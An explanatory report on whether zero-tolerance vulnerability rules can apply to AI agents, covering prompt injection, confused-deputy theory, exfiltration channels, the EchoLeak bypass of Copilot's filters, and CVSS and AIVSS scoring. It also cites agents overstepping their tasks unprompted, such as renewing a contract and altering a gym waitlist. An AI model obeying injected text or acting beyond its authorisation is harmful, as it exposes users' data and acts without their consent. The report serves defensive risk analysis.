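# Zero tolerance for known vulnerabilities and the problem of prompt injection in AI agents

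## What does zero tolerance for known, unmitigated vulnerabilities mean?

Zero tolerance for known, unmitigated vulnerabilities is a common security rule, though its exact wording varies between organisations. An organisation that adopts it commits to not running systems with weaknesses that it knows about and has done nothing to contain. For ordinary software, the rule is demanding but easy to follow, because when someone finds a flaw, the supplier issues a patch and the organisation installs it.

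The rule is hard to apply to AI agents. They read emails, web pages and documents that outsiders may have written, and text in that material can change what the agents do next. Security specialists have called this weakness prompt injection since 2022. It comes from the language models that agents run on, so patching a single product does not eliminate it. The rule's wording allows at least three interpretations, and whether an agent can comply depends on which one applies. Distinguishing them requires some terms from AI and risk management.

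### Agents and prompt injection

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. That text is held in the context window, which limits how much the model can take into account at once. In a typical application, the window contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and any material the request concerns, joined into one sequence.

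An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a governance framework from Singapore, divides an agent into the model, its instructions, its memory and its tools. Tools let the model act on the world outside it, such as by editing a file or querying a database. The model produces text that names a tool and its input, then ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context window. Khoo and colleagues judge agents by what they can do, regardless of which products supply the tools, and treat an agent with more capabilities as inherently riskier.

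An employee might ask the AI assistant their company provides to summarise new emails each morning, look up whatever they refer to in company documents, and reply to routine messages. For these tasks, the assistant legitimately needs permission to read email from anyone, including strangers, open any document the employee may open, and send email in the employee's name.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's aims instead of those of its user or operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, he places it in content that the agent will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a document, so he needs no access to the system. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a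 recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model treats part of it as an instruction. David C explains that this can happen because the model only predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions.

For the email assistant, this means that a stranger needs little more than the employee's address. Suppose his message gets the assistant to search the company's documents and mail him what it finds. He has then gained unauthorised access, meaning access to data or functions he has no right to, and the assistant has exfiltrated data, meaning it has moved data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. He didn't need to log in or steal a password, because the assistant used its own valid permissions on his behalf. Security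 engineers call such a component a confused deputy, because someone without its privileges tricks it into using them for him. A real example is ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT that the security firm Radware disclosed in September 2025, which worked through hidden text in emails that the user later asked to have summarised, according to Scoop's *Why Executives Must Rethink AI Risk Management*.

### Vulnerability, threat and risk

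People often use "vulnerability", "threat" and "risk" interchangeably in everyday speech, so a rule about vulnerabilities is easily mistaken for a rule about risk. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the three terms. A vulnerability is "a condition that enables a threat event to occur". A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm the organisation's operations. Risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and in practice analysts estimate it from the likelihood of a harmful event and its impact. Inherent risk is the risk before management responds to it, and residual risk is what remains after the response.

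The email assistant's vulnerability is that it has useful permissions but no boundary between instructions and content. The threat is the stranger's message. The risk depends on how likely such a message is to work and how much damage it would do. If the company installs a filter or withdraws a permission, the risk that remains is called residual risk.

Quinn and colleagues warn that they use "vulnerability" sometimes for a specific flaw and sometimes for a method of compromise. The difference matters for agents. A company that has dealt with every reported injection flaw in its assistant has no known vulnerability in the narrow sense, but it has had one in the broad sense since it switched the assistant on, because prompt injection is a known method of compromise.

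The same report includes a sample risk register, a table in which an organisation lists its risks and its response to each. One entry covers a PC that might be stolen from a reception area. Multiplying its likelihood of 0.75 by its impact of 0.1 gives an exposure of 7.5%, which counts as low, and the organisation accepts the risk and spends nothing. Another entry covers a portable workstation that holds digital designs and might be left in a taxi. Its likelihood is 0.8 and its impact is 0.7, which gives an exposure of 56%, and the organisation pays $275,000 for disk encryption, remote tracking and backups.

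The PC in reception is a known weakness that nobody has mitigated. Ordinary risk management allows an organization to judge such a weakness minor and leave it alone, but a zero-tolerance rule removes that option.

### Appetite and tolerance

An organisation's most senior leaders first decide its risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. The next step is to set risk tolerance, the measurable limit within which a particular risk must stay. Quinn and colleagues take their definition of tolerance from ISO Guide 73, the international vocabulary of risk management. It describes tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear residual risk, the risk that remains after the response, in order to achieve its objectives. On that definition, zero tolerance refers to residual risk.

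*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy et al., 2025), a companion NIST report, pairs invented statements of risk appetite with tolerance statements that put them into practice. In the pair closest to a zero-tolerance rule, a government agency's appetite statement says that its mission-critical systems must be protected from known cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The matching tolerance statement requires staff to patch critical software flaws, those with a severity score of 10, within 14 days of discovery. This tolerance covers only flaws with the highest possible score and allows two weeks of exposure even for those, although the appetite statement sounds absolute. Staff can also meet it only if a patch exists.

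In another pair of appetite and tolerance statements, a university has no appetite for losing sensitive data but accepts that up to 10% of students' laptops may go missing, as long as nobody stores sensitive data on them. This tolerance is consistent with the zero appetite because a missing laptop would hold no sensitive data, so the university does not have to prevent theft.

The UK Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021), a companion to the British government's risk-management handbook, the Orange Book, contains a published statement of zero tolerance for security risk. It offers departments five sample appetite levels, from averse to eager. For security, the averse level begins with "No tolerance for security risks causing loss or damage" to government property, assets, information or people. The measures listed under it include staff vetting at the highest appropriate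 level, controls on access to information, and restrictions on personal devices in official sites. These measures make loss less likely but not impossible, since a vetted official can still leak a file, so "no tolerance" here means very strict control. The guidance also states that preventing or mitigating every risk is neither feasible nor practical, and that an organisation may at times have to tolerate and monitor a risk beyond its stated appetite.

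Many organisations do not commit to zero tolerance even in their written policies. The *Enterprise Risk Appetite Statement* of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, declares a low appetite for unauthorised access to personal or sensitive data. The British Business Bank also rates its appetite for information security risk as "Low". The University of California's *Digital Risk Appetite Statement* goes further and accepts that the university must take some digital risk to pursue its mission.

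An organisation can also accept some risk overall while ruling out particular outcomes. The Government Security Group's *Working out the project's security risk appetite*, advice for UK government projects last updated in February 2026, contains a model statement for a fictional department with a "minimal" appetite, one step above averse. The department still treats some outcomes as unacceptable, including unauthorised access to personal information in its grant service and one applicant seeing another's confidential records. A rule against known vulnerabilities instead covers the conditions that make such outcomes possible. An organisation can therefore break the rule without suffering any loss, or follow it and still lose data through a flaw that nobody had found.

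### Three readings of the rule

"Zero" goes most naturally with things that one can count, and vulnerabilities are countable in a way that risk is not. A security team can list the known flaws in its systems, mark those without any mitigation and work until no marks remain. "Known" limits the duty to what the organisation has found or others have told it, and so forgives ignorance, though how much it forgives depends on whether the knowledge has to concern a specific flaw or only a type of weakness. Most of the difficulty sits in "unmitigated". To mitigate is to reduce the likelihood or impact of a vulnerability that still exists, whereas remediation, in the vocabulary of official rules, removes it. The rule does not state how much reduction is enough. It can therefore mean any of the following:

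- (a) The organisation may leave no known vulnerability without some mitigation.
- (b) It may leave none without mitigation strong enough to make the remaining risk negligible.
- (c) It may keep no known vulnerability at all, and must remove each one that it finds.

The wording alone favours reading (a). If the rule required removal, the word "unmitigated" would be redundant, because a mitigated vulnerability would also breach the rule. But a rule that any measure satisfies, however weak, fits the phrase "zero tolerance" poorly. The ISO definition of tolerance concerns the risk that remains, which suggests (b). A customer or board member who hears that a company does not tolerate known vulnerabilities may well assume (c).

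Under the Government Finance Function's guidance, organisations should specify whether a risk appetite statement applies to inherent or residual risk. An organisation that wants to avoid inherent risk will probably have to avoid any decision that involves uncertainty. If it limits residual risk instead, it can make such decisions but needs assurance that the risk will stay within the limit. A company that writes "zero tolerance" into its policy without specifying which kind of risk it means has not defined its commitment.

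The three readings give very different results for the email assistant. The company can satisfy (a) in an afternoon by adding a filter that blocks messages containing phrases typical of injection and recording the filter in its risk register. Under (a), the vulnerability then counts as mitigated. David C warns against relying on that kind of filter, since an attacker can rephrase the text in endless ways. The company would still comply with (a), which is a good reason to think (a) is too weak to be worth announcing.

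Under (b) the company has to show that the remaining exposure is negligible, so it needs a threshold and an estimate to compare with it. The potential impact is severe. David C's rule of thumb for a system that calls tools is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. For the assistant, that means a stranger could search every document the employee may open and send mail in the employee's name. With that much at stake, exposure is small only if successful attacks are very rare. Khoo and colleagues expect "significant residual risk" in agentic systems even with several controls in place. That is a general forecast, and the test for a particular agent is how often injections succeed against it with its defences running.

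Reading (c) leaves two options. Developers could change the technology so that text in an email can no longer act as an instruction, though David C thinks it very possible that injection will never be totally mitigated. Or the company could give up the combination of permissions that makes the weakness dangerous, for example by letting the assistant read and search but not send. In the companion NIST report, Quinn and colleagues classify the second option as risk avoidance. They prescribe it when an organisation cannot treat an unacceptable risk at reasonable cost. They note that it may require significant redesign, and they expect such cases to be rare.

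They also say that if no mix of measures brings a risk within its limit, the people who run the system can renegotiate the limit with their managers. The Government Finance Function is stricter. It warns organisations not to redraw an appetite statement merely to change how a tolerated risk looks. If an organisation tolerates a risk beyond its appetite and takes no action to reduce it, or sees no urgency in doing so, the Function asks it to consider whether that reveals its real appetite. A company that professes zero tolerance, reads (b) or (c) into the phrase and leaves the email assistant running unchanged would have to consider whether zero tolerance is its real appetite.

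## How does text that an agent reads lead to unauthorised access and stolen data?

Suppose the company leaves its email assistant running unchanged, and a stranger tries to get its confidential price list with a prompt injection disguised as a customer's enquiry. If the attack works, the stranger gets the price list even though every ordinary security check returns the correct result.

### From a message to a theft

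The company's mail server scans the message for spam, malware and forged senders. It finds plain text from a genuine address and delivers it. In an account of its defences, Microsoft (2025) notes that indirect prompt injection needs no special file format and that an attacker can hide the text from human readers, for instance by making it white on a white background.

The next morning the assistant collects the new mail to summarise it. The mail system confirms that the request comes with a valid login and that the employee may read this mailbox. Permission to read a mailbox covers everything in it, so the assistant receives the stranger's message with the rest. The assistant's software then puts that message in the model's context window along with the employee's request.

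If the injection works, the model's next output includes a call to the document search tool. No permission check applies at this point, because the model has only produced text. The company may run a filter that looks for injections, but Microsoft classes such filters as probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed without catching every one. The attacker cannot be sure of the result either, because these systems do not do exactly the same thing every time, as Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). A message that fails once may therefore work if the attacker sends it again.

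The document store now receives a search under the employee's credentials. It authenticates them, confirming whose they are, and then checks whether that person may open the file. The check passes because the employee has permission. It compares an identity, an operation and a file, but doesn't consider what led the agent to make the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised there.

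The gap widens when one agent hands work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that a user has asked only to summarise invoices. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only limit. The payment service at the end of the chain can authenticate its caller but cannot determine that the call was prompted by text in an inbox message.

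In the last step, the email assistant sends the price list to the stranger. The message comes from the employee's own account, so it passes checks for forged senders, and the outside address is unlikely to stand out because employees write to such addresses all day. An investigator may not find much in the logs afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate and delay detection.

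The stranger has gained unauthorised access, yet the company's systems never granted a permission to anyone who lacked it.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write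 there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler should have written the statistics under its own authority and the debugging output under the customer's, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer with no right to the billing records could not direct output to them.

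The email assistant is also a confused deputy, but Hardy's compiler received the file name in a place reserved for it. Its programmers therefore knew which input came from the customer and could have tied the customer's authority to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists the lack of such a place for the stranger's request among the differences from the classical case, since the hostile request arrives as content inside a document, an email or a tool's response instead of as an explicit call. The decision to act on the request is also probabilistic and depends on the prompt, and the authority behind it may be spread across users, operators, several agents and the services they call.

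*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data while reading web pages, places an agent's confusion in what its principal (the party it acts for) intended. In the traditional confused deputy problem, the confusion is over which principal the program is serving. The email assistant works for the employee throughout, but the model is wrong about what the employee asked for.

That difference matters because a common remedy for confused deputies is to check the user's permissions instead of the program's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack more narrowly, in a way that fits this remedy. The attack occurs when a user isn't permitted to access a resource but the agent is, and the agent opens it for the user. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent, unlike the employee,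 has access to the personnel database. Checking the employee's permissions would stop this.

It would not stop the theft of the price list, because the pair (employee, price list) is in *R*. The check should fail on (stranger, price list), but the stranger never logged in, so the document store doesn't check that pair. David C goes further and argues that developers can mitigate a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable".

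### What a thief needs

This kind of theft is possible when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The email assistant meets all three conditions. Its mailbox is enough to meet the first two, because it holds both confidential correspondence and messages from anyone who knows the address.

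Users can easily give an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out without realising they have combined all three. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models, lets users mix tools from different suppliers, and a tool that is safe alone may add the missing ability. Sometimes a single tool provides all three. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish proposed changes to code. An attacker could file an issue report instructing the agent to copy private material into a proposed change, then read it there.

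Private data and untrusted content are fairly easy to recognise in an agent's configuration. Outward communication is harder to recognise, because many features that nobody thinks of as sending can carry data. Microsoft describes several types:

- **Images.** An agent's answer can include an image stored on an outside server. The browser requests the image automatically, and the address it requests can contain the stolen data.
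- **Links.** A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click on it.
- **Tool calls.** An agent can write data directly to a place that the attacker can read, such as a public code repository.
- **Covert channels.** If an outsider can observe whether the agent has used a certain tool, then using it or not using it reveals one bit of information.

An agent can leak data even through a tool that it needs for its task. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports Microsoft's example of a finance agent that uses an outside service to add details to invoices. The supplier's server changes the tool description, which the model uses as instructions for the service, so that the agent attaches data on unpaid invoices to its request. The user may see the task finish normally. A company might not think to list a tool's own description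 as untrusted outside text.

Willison calls the ways a tool might leak data "almost limitless", and his own posts support this. *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes one from 2026 about a hole in the web-fetching tool of Anthropic's Claude, whose protections against exfiltration had impressed him. When researchers report such flaws, vendors usually close the particular channel. This removes one way to get data out, but the model can still follow injected text.

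### Harm without stolen data

An attacker can damage or defraud a company without getting any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, a design guideline that builds on Willison's trifecta, therefore widens the trifecta's last element to the ability to "change state or communicate externally". Changing state means altering something that persists, such as a record, a file or an account balance.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues, which the email assistant could do today. Its other example is an agent that runs an attacker's commands with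 the user's privileges.

An attacker can also benefit from an agent that does too little. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that sorts alerts for a company's security staff. Malicious text in retrieved material leads the assistant to downgrade a serious incident, so no analyst looks at the incident. The attacker has stolen no credentials and altered no database. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's consent, usually demonstrate success through unauthorised access, raised privileges or exposed data, and this attack produces none of these. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose that testers also count behaviour that defeats the system's purpose, provided that they specify a feasible attack and the objective it violates, so that not every mistake by a model counts as a break-in.

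A company can repair some of this damage, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup. But it may not recover a payment, and OpenAI notes that disclosure cannot always be undone.

### Steered agents, stolen credentials and overreach

Unauthorised activity attributed to an agent can have several causes. An attacker may have steered the agent with injected text, or stolen its credentials and acted directly. The agent may also have gone beyond its task without any attacker involved. These cases can look alike in a log, but they call for different responses.

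*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, describes the steered agent this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." It lists credential theft separately, in which an attacker copies a digital key from an agent or a tool and uses it from somewhere else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners link such thefts to keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly. Cancelling a stolen key locks the thief out, but cancelling the email assistant's key would do little to stop the stranger, because the company would issue a new key and his next message could exploit that one too. An injection can also lead to credential theft, for example if it gets the assistant to forward password-reset emails.

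When an agent oversteps without an attacker, there is no hostile text for a filter to find. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. In a real case that came to light in August 2026, an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which cited ABC News. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved the method.

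### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the security firm Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal company data by emailing someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft programs, and it answers employees' questions using material it retrieves from their organisation's mail and files. The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

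The attacker's email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question to which it seemed relevant. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal documents. Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier that looks for injections missed the email because its instructions seemed to address the human recipient. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise one way of writing them. The answer could therefore include an image whose address contained confidential data, and the browser requested the image automatically. The browser was supposed to contact only approved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft service that would pass the request on.

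Aim called this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, although the employee did have to use Copilot in the normal way. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email by itself. The data left when Copilot displayed an answer. A company that withdrew its email assistant's permission to send would therefore still have to check how the assistant displays images and links.

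*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, reports that the attacker could reach any data in the model's context. The context held the chat history, preloaded details such as names, and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams conversations. Willison (2025), in a link post of the same title, called the attack an extended variant of ones that researchers had already demonstrated against a dozen products. Ravia argues that it was new because earlier attacks needed the user to direct a chatbot to malicious material, or could extract only limited data.

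Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft released a first fix in April, but further problems appeared in May. Aim told The Decoder that a full solution took five months. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the company could install the final fix without customers having to do anything. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June 2025, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

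Aim's statements conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting would have kept the attacker's message out of the model's context, but it would also have stopped Copilot from answering questions about mail from customers or suppliers. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration left most organisations at risk.

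The only known EchoLeak attacks were researchers' demonstrations, so Reddy and Gujral overstate what happened when they call it the first known case of attackers using prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Gruss knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer. Employees would have had little chance of noticing an attack, because the injected text could also make Copilot leave the malicious email out of the sources it listed.

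## Is prompt injection a vulnerability, and how is its severity rated?

EchoLeak has a public identification number and a severity score, so a company that uses Copilot can look it up and confirm that Microsoft has fixed it. The company's own email assistant can also follow instructions in a stranger's message, but nobody has issued a number for that weakness. Security teams usually learn about known vulnerabilities from public lists, so what a rule against them covers depends partly on what those lists contain.

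### Types of weakness and individual flaws

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists types of mistake, such as using outside input in a command without checking it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list contains individual flaws in particular products. The entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, is in the first list, a catalogue of weaknesses "that can become vulnerabilities". In this vocabulary, prompt injection in general is a weakness, while EchoLeak is a vulnerability.

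CVE numbers go to individual flaws because customers can act on them. For example, CVE-2024-3303 is a flaw in GitLab, a platform for developing software, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, lists the affected versions, from 16.0 up to the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. An administrator can compare these with the installed version, upgrade, and record the flaw as fixed. A CVE number for the general fact that language models follow instructions in the text they read would have no range of affected versions and no fix, so every product built on a language model would carry it permanently.

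### Where the main lists put injection

MITRE added CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", in November 2024, after a submission from Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian. MITRE classifies it as a kind of command injection. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing users' input from developers' instructions.

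That description fits direct injection better than the indirect kind that threatens the email assistant. MITRE warns people who assign the category that a different one may be needed when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". CWE-441, the general entry for confused deputies, is a plausible alternative.

MITRE also rates cleaning user input as a highly effective mitigation. Its first example is a program that asks a chatbot to compare two CWE entries, which is fixed by rejecting any input that isn't a CWE number. This works because CWE numbers have a fixed format. An email can contain anything, so the company can't protect its assistant in the same way. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive techniques, lists no countermeasures on its page for the same weakness, *Improper Neutralization of Input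 Used for LLM Prompting*.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published the third edition of its Top 10 risks for applications that use language models on 4 August 2026 and again ranked prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency come next, as SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. The security company Invicti writes that OWASP kept injection first, despite few recorded incidents, because of what OWASP calls a "defense effect". On this view, incidents are few because defenders prevent them, not because the danger is small. That may be true, but the numbers would also be low if practitioners had overestimated the danger, so the ranking is better evidence of expert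 concern than of how often attacks happen.

None of the ten core risks on OWASP's list for agents is called prompt injection. The categories describe what goes wrong, such as tool misuse or manipulation of an agent's goals, and injection appears among the causes. One example under goal manipulation closely resembles the theft of the price list. In it, an attacker emails an inbox that an agent manages, and the agent replies with sensitive information and then deletes the attacker's message.

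The guidance on agents that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026 places injection in the underlying model. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, names five kinds of risk:

- vulnerabilities inherited from language models, including susceptibility to prompt injection;
- a larger attack surface, because agents rely on tools, memory and integrations;
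- complexity that lets failures spread;
- excessive privileges and weak control of identities;
- reduced accountability and visibility.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2) and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue both classify prompt injection as an attack. A company can use them to plan tests, but they do not determine whether a product that fails is defective.

Even when a flaw gets a CVE number, its category may not show that it involves prompt injection. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak under CWE-77, ordinary command injection. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) now lists it under CWE-74, which is broader still. Neither uses CWE-1427, the official category for prompt injection, although MITRE had published that entry seven months before Microsoft disclosed the flaw. A search by that category will therefore miss EchoLeak,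 the best-known case.

### Scoring EchoLeak

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the US non-profit FIRST, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Its base score combines eight metrics. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 (critical), while NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, scored it at 7.5 (high). They chose different values for two of those metrics, according to GCVE's copy of the record.

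| Metric | Microsoft | NIST | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network | How close the attacker must be; here, anywhere on the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low | Whether the attacker can expect repeatable success |
| Privileges required | None | None | What access the attacker needs beforehand |
| User interaction | None | None | Whether another person must take part |
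| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | Whether damage reaches parts under a different security authority |
| Confidentiality | High | High | Loss of secret data |
| Integrity | Low | None | Unauthorised changes to data |
| Availability | None | None | Loss of service |

Each value has a numerical weight, and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formulas that combine them. The first four metrics produce an exploitability score, which is the same for both organisations:

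8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The last three metrics measure impact. High confidentiality loss has a weight of 0.56, low integrity loss 0.22, and no loss 0. Microsoft's values combine as follows:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.657

When scope has changed, a further formula converts this to an impact score:

7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717

The final score is 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.292, which CVSS rounds up to 9.3. NIST's calculation is simpler because it left scope unchanged and recorded no loss of integrity. The impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and adding 3.887 gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. NIST's score would have been 8.6 if it had changed only the scope, or 8.2 if it had changed only integrity.

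Microsoft's and NIST's choices of scope are both defensible. FIRST treats a database as part of an application if it serves only that application. Outlook, Word and Teams also use the mail and files that Copilot retrieved, which supports Microsoft's view that the damage went beyond the vulnerable component. NIST's choice makes sense if Microsoft 365 counts as a single system with one set of permissions.

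Microsoft and NIST both chose "None" for user interaction, which is more doubtful. FIRST reserves that value for flaws that an attacker can exploit without any other user taking part, and EchoLeak worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question. Changing the value to "Required" would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2, which is high, and NIST's to 6.5, which is medium. But the employee only had to use the product normally, and "None" better reflects how little he could have done to avoid the attack.

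### What the score leaves out

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. The closest is attack complexity, which has only two values. FIRST defines it as "Low" if the attacker can expect repeatable success and "High" if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. Changing it to "High" would reduce Microsoft's score for EchoLeak from 9.3 to 7.5. An injection that works once in five attempts and one that works once in five thousand could both be rated "High", although the first is far more dangerous to a company whose assistant reads every incoming message.

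The published score also does not depend on which tools a customer has connected. FIRST tells scorers to assume a reasonable worst case across installations, and to assume the vulnerable configuration if the attack needs one. One company might let an assistant search only its public product catalogue, while another connects the same assistant to its personnel files. An injection flaw in the assistant would have the same published score for both.

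CVSS does let each company correct for this with environmental metrics, which adjust the score for local conditions such as existing safeguards and the importance of the affected system. But suppliers usually publish only the base score, and customers have to make the adjustments themselves. For an agent, they would have to do so again whenever someone connects a new tool.

Some harmful behaviour does not fit CVSS, whose impact metrics cover only confidentiality, integrity and availability. For such cases, Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* recommends a custom scale based on the worst harm to customers. Intigriti runs bug bounties, which are programmes that pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, usually according to severity. A custom scale may suit the product better, but researchers and customers cannot compare its scores with those of other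 products.

### A score designed for agents

OWASP is developing a scoring system for agents called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. It starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to ten characteristics of the agent, including autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and the ability to modify itself. Each characteristic gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The increase is:

(10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten values ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

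The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The assessor adds the increase to the CVSS score and multiplies the total by a mitigation factor, which is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an employee with high privileges plants false material in the database that a public-relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, and the agent's characteristics add up to 7.5. This raises the score by 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06, to an AIVSS score of 8.9 without effective safeguards. When the agent's characteristics account for most of a score, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on a patch. That advice suits prompt injection because a company can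 withdraw a permission even if nobody can repair the model.

AIVSS gives a higher score to an agent that responds differently to the same input, because unpredictable behaviour is one of the ten characteristics it scores. In CVSS, unreliability can lower the score by making the attack more complex. Both adjustments have a basis, since an unpredictable agent is harder to test and also harder to exploit on the first attempt. Neither system uses the attack's measured success rate.

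The scores also bunch near the top. Eight of OWASP's ten worked examples start with CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 and end between 8.9 and 10.0. This makes the system less useful for deciding which flaw to fix first, although OWASP tells users to compare severity bands, not decimals.

No mitigation can reduce an AIVSS score by more than a third. OWASP set this limit because it judges that safeguards cannot eliminate an agent's residual risk. An agent flaw that scores 9.9 without safeguards would still score 6.6, or medium, with strong ones. A company that takes zero tolerance to mean negligible residual risk could not use AIVSS to show that it had dealt with such a flaw. The limit is a design choice, however, and OWASP calls it provisional until organisations report how well their safeguards work.

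According to Westcott's *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (2026), AIVSS is still at an early stage and CVSS remains the primary score. AIVSS requires CVSS version 4.0, but both of EchoLeak's scores use version 3.1, so an assessor would have to rescore the flaw before applying AIVSS.

### When Microsoft accepts a report

A researcher who gets an assistant to follow injected text still has to persuade the supplier that this is a security flaw. Microsoft (2023) added AI to its severity criteria to help decide such cases. It defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". It rates an injection as "Critical" if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without user interaction. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops one level to "Important".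 A separate row in the criteria covers attacks that only influence what the model writes.

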